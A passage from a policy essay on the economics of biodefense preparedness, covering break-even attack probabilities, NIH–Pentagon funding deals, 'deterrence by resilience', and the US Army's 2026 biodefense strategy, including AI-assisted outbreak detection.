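A measure can pass the break-even test and still be a poor use of money, because passing only means it is better than doing nothing. If a dollar spent on a vaccination clinic would return five dollars, a dollar spent on preparedness has to return at least as much. The break-even chance is then five times as high, or 0.9 percent a year in the $100 billion example. That is a demanding standard, but 0.9 percent is still below the rough annual frequency of severe natural pandemics.

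To compare programs fairly, analysts need to treat deaths, time and uncertainty the same way for each. In *Principles and Standards for Benefit-Cost Analysis of Public Health Preparedness*, Cook (2010) drafted common rules for measures as different as vaccine stockpiles, disease surveillance and school closures. Without such rules, an agency can make its favorite program look best by choosing a higher value for a life.

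Biodefense competes with public health for money. Mauroni describes a 2026 agreement under which the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, will pay the Pentagon to develop protection against pandemic influenza, emerging diseases and weapons. He cites press reports that the institutes considered moving $1.9 billion before settling on $700 million, enough to fund the $180 million-a-year program for nearly four years. Some of the work may benefit ordinary patients, so not all of the money is lost to public health. But Mauroni points out that the health department already had ways to pay for such research, and that neither department announced the deal.

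Whether new spending displaces routine care depends on which budget it comes from. A state health department that buys respirators might have to close a clinic, which would not happen if the money came from the military budget. Under the 2026 National Resilience Strategy, states are expected to maintain stockpiles themselves.

### Can resilience deter an attack?

The calculations so far assume that preparing does not change the chance of an attack. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, argue that it would lower it. They propose "deterrence by resilience", in which a country detects outbreaks, limits the damage and recovers so quickly that adversaries lose confidence that an attack would give them any advantage. They distinguish this from punishing attackers and from denying them weapons or success. The distinction from denial is thin, because an attacker whose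 victims recover quickly has been denied success. Pentagon officials still speak of denial. *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, published by the military's media service, DVIDS, describes plans for a "denial defense" that would make biological weapons seem "strategically futile".

Even a small deterrent effect would greatly lower the break-even chance. Suppose an attack would cause $3 trillion in losses, of which the equipment would avert $100 billion. If knowing about the equipment also deterred one attacker in ten, the average benefit per planned attack would be 0.1 × $3 trillion + 0.9 × $100 billion, or $390 billion. The break-even chance would fall from 0.18 percent to less than 0.05 percent. But most of the benefit would then come from deterrence, which nobody can observe, so a planner could justify a weak program by assuming that it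 deters attackers.

The argument is most plausible for states. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues attribute states' past restraint to international condemnation and the risk of a disease spreading back to their own people. They worry that AI-assisted design could weaken that restraint by making weapons easier to control and harder to trace. A government planning a secret attack to cripple a rival's army or workforce would have less to gain if the rival could notice the outbreak early and keep its ports and power plants running. The attacker would also have to know about these defenses and believe they work, so a secret stockpile would not deter it. Civilian respirators are less likely than fallout shelters to look like preparation for war.

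The US Army expects this kind of attack. In the foreword to its 2026 biodefense strategy, then-Army Secretary Dan Driscoll wrote that adversaries see biological agents as a way to disrupt logistics and paralyze mobilization. Vincent (2026) reports in *Army turning to AI in its fight against biological threats* that the strategy makes biodefense a concern for the whole Army, whereas the 2021 version treated it more as a medical and chemical specialty. The Army plans to combine environmental, clinical and intelligence data and use AI to spot outbreaks sooner, with people checking the results. An official told Vincent that the strategy has no offensive component.

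The Army's goal is to be able to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035. In *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to 'fight through' it*, Tucker (2026) reports that officials hope showing the Army can operate through a pandemic might discourage an attack. That is plausible, but soldiers travel on railways and through ports that civilians run. An enemy could stop a deployment by infecting dock workers, so the deterrent depends partly on civilian respirators, which the Army's strategy does not buy. Mauroni doubts that Army leaders will put much time or money into biological threats at all. If he is right, an adversary would have little reason to be deterred.

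Terrorists may want fear or attention more than military advantage, and a small attack can provide both. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and infected seventeen others, but the cleanup cost billions of dollars. Respirators in power plants would not have changed that, though quick treatment and believable public advice might have limited the fear. Terrorists can switch weapons. After repeated failed attempts to use anthrax and botulinum toxin, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve gas sarin in 1995. States can switch too, for instance from infecting people to destroying crops.

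People who want to die, or who believe that the world should end, may attack without a good chance of strategic gain. Researchers who release a pathogen by accident do not choose to attack. Resilience can limit the harm these people cause but cannot dissuade them, so a planner should assume no deterrent effect and return to the 0.18 percent figure.
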